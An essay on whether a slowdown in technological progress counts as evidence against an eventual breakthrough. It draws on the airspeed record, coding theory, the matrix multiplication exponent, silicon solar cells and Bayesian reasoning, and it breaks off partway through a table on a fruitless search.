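# Whether slowing progress is evidence against an eventual technological breakthrough

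## What the question asks

Many technologies improve quickly for some years and then more slowly, and forecasters disagree about what the slowdown means. Some take it as a sign that the technology is near its limit and that a hoped-for further advance will probably not come. Others answer that the pace of progress is a poor guide to how high the limit is. This disagreement has a long history in engineering, and it now comes up most often in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

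### A record that stopped

The official airspeed record is an example. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first recognised mark in 1906, at 41 km/h. Propeller aircraft had raised it to 755 km/h by 1939, and jets took over after the war. On 28 July 1976, two US Air Force officers, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan, flew a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird reconnaissance aircraft at 3,529.56 km/h. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, celebrated the mark as unbeaten in *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), and it still stands ten years later.

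| Period | Record at start (km/h) | Record at end (km/h) | Average gain per year (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1939 | 41 | 755 | 22 |
| 1939–1945 | 755 | 976 | 34 |
| 1945–1965 | 976 | 3,332 | 121 |
| 1965–1976 | 3,332 | 3,530 | 18 |
| 1976–2026 | 3,530 | 3,530 | 0 |

One reader of this table sees a limit, and another sees a pause. A passage in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about AI forecasts, has room for both. On its account each type of engine improved until it reached its fundamental limits and a better type replaced it. The last type topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. (The essay calls that last type the ramjet, which is loose. The official file that This Day in Aviation's *27 July 1976* reproduces, for a record the SR-71 set one day earlier, has the aircraft in the turbojet group.)

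The details of the record flight fit a pause in progress better than a limit, although the engine temperature approached 427 °C, which could suggest a limit. *Absolute Blackbirds* (Rhodes, 2011) reports that the Air Force wanted something special for the US bicentennial and looked at what a typical training sortie could accomplish. Joersz and Morgan lost an engine just after the start of their second timed run and still beat the old record by almost 200 km/h. Several other pilots flew the aircraft faster outside sanctioned attempts. Joersz attributes the long wait for a new record to a shift of emphasis in aerospace from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth.

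None of this settles how fast a crewed jet could go. In *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?*, Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) argue that the SR-71's airframe could exceed the aircraft's known top speed and that new engines might make this possible. There are also reports that NASA has moved one SR-71 into a hangar for inspection and explored returning it to flight. NASA has not confirmed them, but D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026), in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?*, quote its head, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the agency is "getting back in the business of flying high and fast again". A pause can be hard to end. Nobody makes the SR-71's special fuel any more, the ground equipment is gone, and most of the people who knew the aircraft have retired or died, according to *Vrátí se SR-71 Blackbird do vzduchu?*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

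### The terms

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing related terms. *Deceleration*, or a slowdown, means that improvement per unit of time is falling, whatever the cause. The airspeed record decelerated after 1965, when the average gain dropped from 121 km/h a year to 18.

A *plateau* is a period in which the measured record improves little or not at all. The airspeed record has been on a plateau for the fifty years since 1976. Actual performance can still improve during a plateau. For example, the official record did not change from 1939 to 1945, but a German rocket aircraft secretly reached 1,004 km/h in October 1941. Plateaus can also end. The piston-engine record set in 1939 stood for thirty years, and piston-engined aircraft have since passed 850 km/h.

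A *limit*, or ceiling, is a level that performance cannot exceed, and the word means little unless one says what is being limited. The SR-71's 1976 record of 3,530 km/h was never a limit on crewed flight, because Pete Knight had flown the X-15 rocket plane at 7,274 km/h in 1967. Woolen, in *Mission Possible*, an Air Force article, more accurately describes it as the record for jet-powered airplanes. If there is a ceiling near 3,500 km/h, it applies only to that kind of aircraft.

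The *threshold* is the level of performance that would count as the breakthrough, and the *breakthrough* is crossing it, whether by a sudden step or by gradual gains. Suppose the threshold is Mach 4 (four times the speed of sound) in a crewed jet. At the altitude where the SR-71 set its 1976 speed record, Mach 4 is about 4,300 km/h, some 750 km/h faster than the record. A limit of 4,000 km/h for such aircraft would rule out the breakthrough, but a limit of 5,000 km/h would leave it possible. To rule out a breakthrough, one must therefore show that the technology's limit is below the threshold, not just that it has a limit or is getting close to one.

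Slow progress also does not settle whether a breakthrough will eventually come. If the speed record had kept rising at its slow pace of 1965 to 1976, it would have passed Mach 4 in about 2019.

*Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of effort or input yields less improvement than the one before. It differs from deceleration, which is a slowing of progress over time, and either can occur without the other. The following example uses two invented laboratories, each working on a device whose quality it measures in points.

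| Year | Lab A: researchers | Lab A: points gained | Lab A: points per researcher | Lab B: researchers | Lab B: points gained | Lab B: points per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Lab A has steeply diminishing returns but no deceleration, because it doubles its staff every year. Lab B decelerates steeply without diminishing returns, because its managers are moving people elsewhere while those who remain each achieve as much as before. An observer who saw only the points gained each year would worry about Lab B and not Lab A, which is probably the wrong way round if the worry is that the ideas are running out. By Joersz's account, the airspeed record is like Lab B. That account is plausible, but it comes from one well-placed witness and can't be established without figures for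 what governments spent on speed in those decades.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" to describe at least three different findings, and they can switch between them mid-argument without anyone noticing.

Economists use the meaning just defined, less gain per unit of input. The economist Scott Sumner had it in mind in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, a November 2024 blog post about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. He doubted that someone who had absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks would know even twice as much economics after reading a hundred more. Charts can hide this kind of diminishing return. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes this complaint about well-known plots that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a language model's error falls steadily as its developers add computing power, data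 and size. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the input. If each step takes ten times as much input as the last, a straight line on such a chart means that the input needed for further improvement is rising rapidly.

Journalists and investors often mean less gain per year instead. Sumner's post shifts from the first meaning to this one. It starts with what an extra book or data set adds, and ends by suggesting that development is in "a bit of a lull" and that very advanced AI may arrive later than its proponents expect. That step needs a further premise about how fast the inputs are growing, because Lab A's returns fell by three quarters while its yearly progress did not change.

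The third meaning is a smaller gain than an already flattening trend had predicted. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made this point in the comments under Sumner's post. He wrote that developers had long ago measured how the gains from data shrink, and that they planned their models around the resulting *power law*, a rule by which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. That month's rumours about disappointing new models mattered to him only because they suggested a shortfall beyond the decline that everyone in the field expected. A one-line summary on his website, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, also defines the phrase as results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

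Suppose past experience leads a team to expect gains of 8, 4 and 2 points from three successive doublings of its budget. A gain of 4 from the second doubling is a diminishing return in the economist's sense, but the team expected it and has no reason to revise its forecast, as it would if the gain were 1. Even a careful writer can easily lose the distinction between diminishing returns and returns that fall short of expectations. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, Branwen wrote that the vast increase in the model's size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". In the economist's sense, this contradicts his later remark that returns have diminished from the start. The two statements are consistent if the earlier essay meant that GPT-3 did not fall short of the trend.

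A shortfall against the trend is usually more informative about an eventual breakthrough than a slowdown alone, because a forecaster who knew the trend has already accounted for the expected part of the slowdown. But measuring a shortfall requires a trend that someone wrote down beforehand. Nobody seems to have done this for the airspeed record, so we know only that progress was slower than before.

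### Exponential and logistic curves

Arguments about slowdowns use two curves. An *exponential* has no upper limit and grows by the same proportion in each equal period, so each step is bigger than the last, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. The usual illustration, which Astral Codex Ten also uses, is the total number of cases in an epidemic. At first every infected person infects others and the total grows exponentially. Later most people have already caught the disease, the infection finds few new hosts, and the growth dies away. The best-known formula for such a curve is the *logistic*:

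K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the curve is approximately exponential. At t₀ the term equals 1, so the value is K/2. Long after t₀ the term is close to zero, so the value is close to K.

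With K = 100 and r = 1 per year, the values from three years before t₀ to three years after it are roughly 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95. The yearly gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. They grow until t₀ and shrink afterwards, so t₀ is the *inflection point*, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. In a logistic, this point is always at half the ceiling. The exponential that matches the curve's early growth has values of roughly 5, 14, 37 and 100 over the three years up to t₀, so it is close to the logistic at first but twice as high by the inflection point.

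Whether a curve counts as slowing can depend on the unit. The logistic's percentage growth slows from the start: its value multiplies by about 2.5 in the first of those years, 2.3 in the second and 1.9 in the third, even though the gains in points are still growing. Two people looking at the same years can reasonably disagree about whether there is a slowdown if one counts points and the other percentages.

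### Evidence, and the claim it bears on

An observation is *evidence against* a claim if it lowers the probability of the claim, which is much weaker than disproving it. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of crewed Mach 4 flight from 60 to 50 per cent after learning that progress has plateaued is treating the plateau as evidence against it, even though they still think it as likely as not. A slowdown does not prove a breakthrough impossible, but the question is whether it should change the probability of one, and by how much.

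The answer also depends on which probability is meant, because the same slowdown can affect the chance that a crewed jet will fly at Mach 4 by 1990 very differently from the chance that one ever will. In 1976 the speed record was about 750 km/h short of Mach 4. At the pace of 1945 to 1965, closing that gap would have taken about six years, and at the pace of the following decade, more than forty. A forecaster who noticed the change had good reason to cut the chance for 1990 drastically. The chance of it ever happening needed a much smaller cut, if any, because the record would still have reached Mach 4 eventually at the slower pace.

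People who argue about slowdowns often leave open which of the two claims they mean. Sumner's claim was about timing. He expected very capable AI to come more slowly than some of its proponents thought. One commenter replied that this is almost a tautology, since on any disputed question nearly everybody is less extreme than somebody, and that without a number the claim can hardly turn out false. That seems right, and naming a date would fix the problem. The claim that a breakthrough will eventually happen has a different weakness, which is that no plateau, however long, can refute it.

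The opposing sides each have a slogan. One is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Astral Codex Ten finds this annoying to hear about AI but concedes that it is technically true, because no process can grow forever. But the slogan doesn't specify how high the ceiling is or when growth will slow, and a ceiling far above the threshold would not prevent a breakthrough. The other side replies that a slowdown gives no information about the limit. Taken literally, this is a bold claim, because it means that two technologies could slow down in exactly the same way for however long we observed them, and one could still eventually pass every level while the other never passed a fixed one.

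## The argument that slowing says nothing about a limit

The claim that a slowdown gives no information about the limit rests on a short mathematical argument. If a record never falls, each year adds a gain, possibly zero, and the record at any date is the sum of the gains so far. The record therefore has a ceiling exactly when that sum stays below some fixed number, however many years are added.

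### The premises

*If a total has a ceiling, its yearly gains must eventually shrink towards zero.* If the ceiling is 100 points, at most ten years can bring a gain of 10 points or more, and at most a hundred can bring a gain of 1 point or more. Only a finite number of years can bring a gain of any given size, however small, and every gain after those years is smaller. The gains need not shrink from the start, as the logistic curve shows.

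*Unbounded improvement can also slow.* Suppose a technology's quality equaled the base-10 logarithm of its age in years. It would reach 1 point in year 10, 2 points in year 100 and 3 points in year 1,000. Progress would keep slowing, but quality would eventually pass every level.

The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., behaves in the same way. Its terms shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit. Nicole Oresme proved this in the fourteenth century by grouping the terms. Together 1/3 and 1/4 make more than 1/2, because neither is smaller than 1/4. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, also make more than 1/2, because none is smaller than 1/8, and the same is true of the next eight. There are infinitely many such groups, so the total eventually passes any number. Squaring every term gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which also grows more and more slowly but never reaches 1.645.

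*A ceiling can lie above the threshold*, as it would for Mach 4 if crewed jets could reach 5,000 km/h but no more.

Slowing alone therefore doesn't show whether there is a limit or where it is. Concluding that progress is bounded because it is slowing, as bounded things do, is the same mistake as concluding that an animal is a cat because it has four legs, as cats do.

### Three paths to a threshold of 40

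Suppose a breakthrough means reaching 40 points, and three technologies each gain 10 points in their first year. Path A gains 10/n points in year n, so its first five gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. On path B, each gain is 0.7 times the previous one, so the first five are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4. On path C, each gain is 0.85 times the previous one.

| Total after | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
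| 1 year | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 years | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.7 |
| 5 years | 22.8 | 27.7 | 37.1 |
| 6 years | 24.5 | 29.4 | 41.5 |
| 15 years | 33.2 | 33.2 | 60.8 |
| 31 years | 40.3 | 33.3 | 66.2 |
| Ceiling | none | 33.3 | 66.7 |

When each gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the total approaches the first gain divided by 1 − r. The ceiling is therefore 10/0.3, or about 33.3, for path B and 10/0.15, or about 66.7, for path C. Path A's gains form ten times the harmonic series, so its total has no ceiling.

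After five years B is ahead of A and has slowed slightly less, since its yearly gain has fallen by 76 per cent and A's by 80 per cent. Yet A narrowly overtakes B in year 15 and crosses the threshold of 40 in year 31, while B never reaches it. Ranking the two at year five, whether by level or by severity of slowdown, would therefore favour the path that never crosses. Path C has a ceiling but crosses in year 6, long before A, which has no ceiling.

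Path A has no ceiling, but it does not pass Path C's ceiling until year 441 or reach 100 points until year 12,367, so a forecaster would prefer Path C for most practical purposes.

A sceptic could say that a careful observer would tell these paths apart because they follow different rules. A stronger form of the argument blocks this reply by changing each path only after year five. If A's first five years stay exactly the same but each later gain is 0.7 times the one before, the new path never passes 27.5. If B's first five years stay the same but the gain in each later year n is 12/n, the new path has no ceiling and crosses 40 in year 15. The same kind of change can be made after fifty years, or five hundred, so no finite record, however precise, logically implies a ceiling or rules one out.

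### Acceleration does not show the absence of a limit

The same reasoning applies to progress that is speeding up. A logistic curve has a ceiling even in its early years, when growth is nearly exponential, so an observer who saw only those years could not deduce that the technology was unbounded. People who dismiss a slowdown as uninformative but cite a recent acceleration as proof of great progress to come are applying the argument inconsistently.

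### Compatible with either, but not equally

The main objection is that the argument doesn't establish that slowing provides no evidence about a limit. It shows only that a slowdown is compatible with a low ceiling, a high one or none, which is a much weaker claim. A cough is compatible with both pneumonia and a cold, and doctors still take note of it. If compatibility with both outcomes made an observation worthless, no record could bear on any forecast, because every finite record is compatible with every future.

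An observer can see the pattern of the gains as well as the slowing. Dividing each year's gain by the previous year's gives 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8 on path A, and 0.7 every time on path B. If the data are free of noise and the rule behind the gains stays the same, these ratios are enough to distinguish the paths by year 3 and to calculate B's ceiling. If the ratio stays at r, the remaining gains add up to the latest gain times r/(1 − r). After five years that is 2.4 × 0.7/0.3, or 5.6 points, on top of the 27.7 already reached.

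Ratios that rise towards 1, as path A's do, are harder to interpret. Gains of 10/n², which run 10, 2.5, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4, also have ratios that rise towards 1, but their total never passes 16.5. A finer test, known as Raabe's test, can distinguish many such cases. It takes the fraction by which this year's gain exceeds next year's and multiplies it by the number of the year. If the result settles above 1, the total is bounded, and if it settles below 1, the total is unbounded. For gains of 10/n² the result approaches 2. For path A it is exactly 1, where the test is inconclusive and a still finer one is needed. A very small change in the pattern can therefore determine whether there is a ceiling, and real data are noisy enough to hide that change.

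I think the objection succeeds against the slogan, but it assumes that the process behind the gains will go on as before, which the mathematics does not show. In the spliced paths above, the rule changed after year 5. Whether technologies change in this way is an empirical question, as is how far a given pattern should move the odds. In a few fields, theory gives a limit independently of the record, so we can check how good the slowdowns were as evidence.

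### Error-correcting codes

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that every noisy communication channel has a *capacity*, a transmission rate below which a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes and above which no code can. His proof did not show how to build such a code, so engineers knew the limit before they had a practical way to approach it. They usually express a code's distance from the limit as the extra signal power it needs, in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two.

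Coding theory progressed quickly in its first two decades, but it produced no truly practical code that reached capacity, as *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015) recounts. A workshop held in St. Petersburg, Florida, in April 1971 became famous for a talk remembered as "coding is dead". No written record of the meeting seems to survive, so Costello and Forney's history *Channel Coding* relies on a column that the engineer Bob Lucky wrote many years later. In Lucky's telling, the speaker, Ned Weldon, complained that coding theorists were a small, inbred group too long isolated from reality, which is more a complaint about relevance than a claim that the field had reached a limit. Costello and Forney suggest Weldon really meant that *algebraic* coding, the dominant approach of the time, was dead or had at least reached diminishing returns.

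The distances below are for codes that send two bits for every bit of data.

| Year | Technique | Distance from Shannon's limit | Extra power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Sequential decoding, at its theoretical best | 2.3 dB | about 70% |
| 1993 | Turbo codes | 0.5 dB | about 12% |
| 2001 | Low-density parity-check codes | 0.04 dB | about 1% |

Sequential decoding was among the strongest practical techniques of 1971, but it could come no closer to capacity because its average workload grows without bound past a point called the cutoff rate. Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes in 1993. The 2001 figure comes from a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, too long for most uses. Polar codes began as an attempt to raise the cutoff rate and later reached capacity in theory.

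So the slowdown around 1971 was a poor guide to later progress in coding. Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check codes around 1960, but engineers could not make much use of them with the hardware of the day. Costello and Forney attribute the later success of coding both to new classes of codes and to integrated circuits that let designers run almost any reasonable algorithm.

A defender of Weldon could answer that 2.3 dB is less than a factor of two in power, so the field was already fairly near its ceiling. That is true, so whether a breakthrough was still possible depends largely on how big an improvement counts as one. A 90 per cent cut in the power needed in 1971 was impossible at that rate, but a cut of a third was achieved 22 years later.

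### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n to the power 2.81, and mathematicians have since tried to find the lowest possible exponent, called ω (omega). The answer has n² entries, and writing them down takes n² steps, so ω cannot be less than 2. Until late 2026 nobody had proved that ω is greater than 2, and *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes that many researchers optimistically conjectured that it is exactly 2.

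The table gives the best proven exponent at several dates. All but the last row come from the list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). The right-hand column uses a floor of 2.25, which OpenAI claimed to have proved in November 2026.

| Date | Best proven exponent | Distance above 2 | Distance above 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.807 | 0.557 |
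| 1981 | 2.522 | 0.522 | 0.272 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 2014 | 2.3729 | 0.373 | 0.123 |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 0.371 | 0.121 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990. In the next 36 years it fell by 0.0043, about 170 times slower per year. The August 2026 figure comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), which used machine learning to improve the fourth decimal place. At the average pace since 1990, reaching 2.25 would have taken about another thousand years.

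The four improvements from 2010 to 2021 also shrank each time, from roughly 0.0018 to 0.0008, 0.00004 and 0.000004. An observer in 2021 who applied the ratio method, even with a generous ratio of one half, would have forecast a floor at about 2.37286, with less than 0.00001 still to gain. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the furthest the method behind it could go. The next improvement, in 2023, was about 230 times larger than the one before.

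A theorem explains much of the stall. Since 1990 every record had come from refinements of Strassen's *laser method*, applied to one particular algebraic object. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) studied the limits of that approach. According to the entry *Matrix Multiplication* in an online list of open problems, it showed that the method as then used could not get below 2.3725, and that a broad family of generalisations could not get below about 2.3078. The ratio forecast of 2.37286 was therefore close to a real limit, but only for one version of one method. The 2023 record got below 2.3725 with a refinement that the first result did not cover.

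In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by an unnamed internal AI model, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This lowered the bound by 0.121, the largest drop since 1981 and about 28 times all earlier gains since 1990 combined. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* dates the manuscript to 2 October. Zadeh's paper, which lowered the old record by 0.00002, is dated 6 October.

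Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the jump to a single new technique. Strassen's construction of the 1980s packs two small matrix products together so that they share some variables and take little computation. But a shared index acts as a column number in one product and a row number in the other, so one cannot simply fuse the two into a larger product. The laser method avoids this problem by discarding part of the structure, which loses efficiency. The new technique combines very many copies of the construction and fuses the pieces with an overhead that becomes negligible. Applied once to Strassen's original construction, it lowers the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322, which is below anything the laser method achieved in four decades with better constructions.

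Outside mathematicians soon rebuilt the proof. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a version that holds in every number system of the relevant kind, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave one that constructs the algorithm explicitly. None of these proofs will speed up computers soon, because the exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without end. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's argument yields "no competitive finite matrix size". A forecaster who defined a breakthrough as faster software would not count the October 2026 result as one.

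The new method was soon shown to have a limit too. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved that no combination of its present ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released a further preprint, claiming that no method of any kind can do better. The proof is by contradiction. With an exponent below 9/4, one could compress the circuits that check lists for repeated entries further than is possible. If the proof holds, the largest advance in 45 years reached the lowest possible exponent, and anyone who took the acceleration as a sign of more to come was proved wrong within weeks.

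The claim still needs checking. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, but the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) says this covers only a narrower statement, for circuits that never divide. Confirmation was still pending in early December, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Xataka adds that OpenAI had withdrawn three other papers in October over a sign error. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. The two claims cannot both be right, but under either, the record in August 2026 was at least 0.121 above the true floor, and that gap was not apparent from the slow progress since 1990.

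### Silicon solar cells

Progress in the efficiency of silicon solar cells did slow near the theoretical maximum. A cell made from a single layer of silicon cannot turn all sunlight into electricity, because light with too little energy passes through without freeing any electrons, and light with more than enough loses the surplus as heat. Some of the freed electrons also fall back and pass their energy to other electrons before the cell can use it. Armin Richter, Martin Hermle and Stefan Glunz calculated in 2013 that these losses cap the efficiency at about 29.4 per cent.

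| Year | Record efficiency | Distance below 29.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 6% | 23.4 points |
| 1985 | 20% | 9.4 points |
| 1999 | 25.0% | 4.4 points |
| 2014 | 25.6% | 3.8 points |
| 2017 | 26.7% | 2.7 points |
| 2025 | 27.8% | 1.6 points |

Bell Laboratories built the 6 per cent cell of 1954, and the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced the 27.8 per cent cell in April 2025. The record efficiency rose by about 0.36 points a year between 1985 and 1999, and by 0.04 points a year over the following fifteen years. An observer who took this slowdown as a sign of a nearby ceiling would have been right, because the 1999 record was already 85 per cent of the maximum.

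Even so, the slowdown did not show how near the ceiling was. After 2014 progress sped up again to about 0.2 points a year, as manufacturers moved to cell designs that lose fewer electrons at the surfaces and contacts. Those gains covered more than half of the remaining distance to the ceiling. In 2014 a forecaster with a threshold of 27 per cent would have been wrong to give up, and one with a threshold of 30 per cent would have been right. Both would have seen the same fifteen years of tiny gains, so they would have needed the physics to know which threshold could be reached.

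## How much a slowdown should change a probability

Only one of the two solar-cell forecasters of 2014 would have been right to give up, but the slowdown could still have been relevant to both. Probability theory gives a rule for how much a slowdown should change a probability.

### The likelihood ratio

The rule requires estimates of how probable the slowdown was if the breakthrough will never come and how probable it was if the breakthrough will come eventually. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds of "never" before the slowdown by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents as the link between what a hypothesis implies about the evidence and how far the evidence supports it.

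Suppose that 90 per cent of technologies that never reach their threshold slow down early, and so do 60 per cent of those that eventually reach it. An early slowdown then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of "never". A prior probability of 30 per cent for "never" is odds of 3 to 7, which the slowdown should raise to 4.5 to 7, or about 39 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the successful technologies slowed down early, the ratio would be 9 and the new probability would be about 79 per cent.

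A slowdown is no evidence only if the ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the slowdown was equally probable whether or not the breakthrough will come. The examples of bounded and unbounded paths show only that a slowdown is possible in both cases. Anyone who holds that a slowdown is no evidence is making a claim about how often successful technologies slow down on the way. That claim might be true, but it has to be supported with historical records rather than a theorem.

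### Three hypotheses

An eventual breakthrough could come from the present method, or that method could stall and a different one could succeed later, as happened with error-correcting codes. The following example uses invented numbers and treats the two cases separately.

| Hypothesis | Probability at the start | Chance of a slowdown within five years | Probability after a slowdown | Probability after no slowdown |
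|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is below the threshold (never) | 30% | 90% | 44% | 8% |
| The present method stalls, but a successor succeeds | 40% | 70% | 46% | 31% |
| The present method suffices | 30% | 20% | 10% | 62% |

The calculation for the fourth column starts by multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of a slowdown. This gives 27, 28 and 6 per cent, which add up to 61 per cent, the overall chance of a slowdown. "Never" accounts for 27 of those 61 points, or 44 per cent. The last column uses the same calculation with the chances of no slowdown.

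The chance of an eventual breakthrough falls from 70 to 56 per cent, while the chance that the present method will suffice falls from 30 to 10 per cent. A slowdown was 4.5 times as probable under "never" as under "the present method suffices", but only about 1.3 times as probable as under "a successor succeeds". With these inputs, a slowdown is strong evidence that the present method will not suffice, but only weak evidence that the breakthrough will never happen.

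### Conservation of expected evidence

The two possible results for "never", 44 and 8 per cent, are not independent of each other. A slowdown has a 61 per cent chance and its absence a 39 per cent chance, and the average of the results, weighted by those chances, is 30 per cent, exactly the starting figure. This holds for any inputs. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

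where P(H | E) is the probability of H once one has observed E. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule the name by which readers of the blog LessWrong know it. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also lists its older names in probability theory, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

By this rule, anyone who would raise their estimate if fast progress continued must lower it at least somewhat if progress slows. Arguments about progress are often inconsistent on this point. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 70 per cent chance of a breakthrough and accepts the invented numbers above. The forecaster would go up to 92 per cent after five years without a slowdown, but would call a slowdown uninformative and stay at 70. The average of those two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is about 79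 per cent, so the forecaster either should have started at 79 or must go below 70 if progress slows.

Yudkowsky's own example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee described trials in which courts treated both fear and calm after arrest as proof of guilt. Each inference can sound reasonable alone, and the fault shows only when one asks what the court would have concluded from the opposite behaviour. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance. Forecasters could do the same with slowdowns by recording beforehand how probable they think a slowdown is under each hypothesis.

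The more surprising a result is, the more it moves the forecast. In the example, a slowdown was the more likely outcome and raises the probability of "never" by 14 points, while the absence of one, which was less likely, lowers it by 22. In the extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that a slowdown is coming should already hold the opinion they will have after it. This idea is related to what philosophers call the Reflection Principle. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the principle as a case of deferring to one's future self as an advisor, and amends it to allow for cases where that future self has lost information.

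A forecaster who would raise the probability of a breakthrough if progress sped up can treat a slowdown as neutral without violating conservation of expected evidence. Progress can also stay steady, and the rule requires only that steady and slowing progress lower the probability on average. The forecaster could therefore lower it only when progress stays steady. That would make steady progress worse news than a slowdown, though, and it is hard to think of a technology for which that would make sense.

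### When the update vanishes

The next table keeps the starting probabilities at 30, 40 and 30 per cent and changes only the chances of a slowdown.

| Case | Chance of a slowdown: never / successor / present method | "Never" after a slowdown | "Never" after no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% / 70% / 20% | 44% | 8% |
| Successful technologies seldom slow down | 90% / 30% / 10% | 64% | 5% |
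| Nearly everything slows down | 90% / 90% / 80% | 31% | 23% |
| Everything is equally likely to slow down | 90% / 90% / 90% | 30% | 30% |
| The ceiling is low but some way off | 50% / 70% / 20% | 31% | 29% |
| The ceiling is low but a long way off | 30% / 70% / 20% | 21% | 37% |

The claim that "a slowdown means nothing" is most defensible in the third and fourth cases. In one, everyone expected a slowdown anyway, as Branwen said of language models, whose returns had shrunk in a known way from the start. In the other, the slowdown has an obvious outside cause. If a government halves the budget for fast aircraft, progress will very probably slow whether the ceiling is low or high, so the slowdown loses most of its value as evidence about the ceiling.

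A technology can have a ceiling below the level needed for a breakthrough and still be too far from that ceiling for it to affect progress in the next five years. A slowdown in those years then points to trouble with the present method, and it leaves the probability that the breakthrough never happens almost unchanged or even lowers it. This is probably uncommon, but it means that a slowdown doesn't always raise that probability.

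The starting probabilities matter too. With the original chances of a slowdown, the likelihood ratio between "never" and "eventually" is about 1.85. A forecaster who starts at 5 per cent for "never", and splits the rest between the other two hypotheses in the same proportion as before, would rise only to 9 per cent. If a forecaster never believed that the present method would suffice, and thinks stalled methods slow down equally often whether or not a successor is coming, the slowdown doesn't change their probability of "never".

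A forecaster can also easily count the same slowdown twice. One who multiplies by 1.85 after five slow years, and by 1.85 again after the next five, is assuming that the second period provided independent evidence, which it usually doesn't. Once the present method has stalled, more slow years are likely whether the breakthrough will never come or will come later from a successor method, so those years do little to distinguish the two possibilities.

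The calculation depends on numbers like 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and for most technologies nobody has good estimates of them. The best source would be how often stalled technologies have recovered, but this is also hard to measure. Even without it, the calculation is useful because two people who disagree about a slowdown can use it to find out whether they differ about the starting probabilities or about how often successful technologies slow down.

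### A search that keeps failing

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, posed a related puzzle about searches that have found nothing so far. They asked people to imagine looking for a letter. There is an 80 per cent chance that an assistant put it in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance that he left it somewhere else. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time.

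| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
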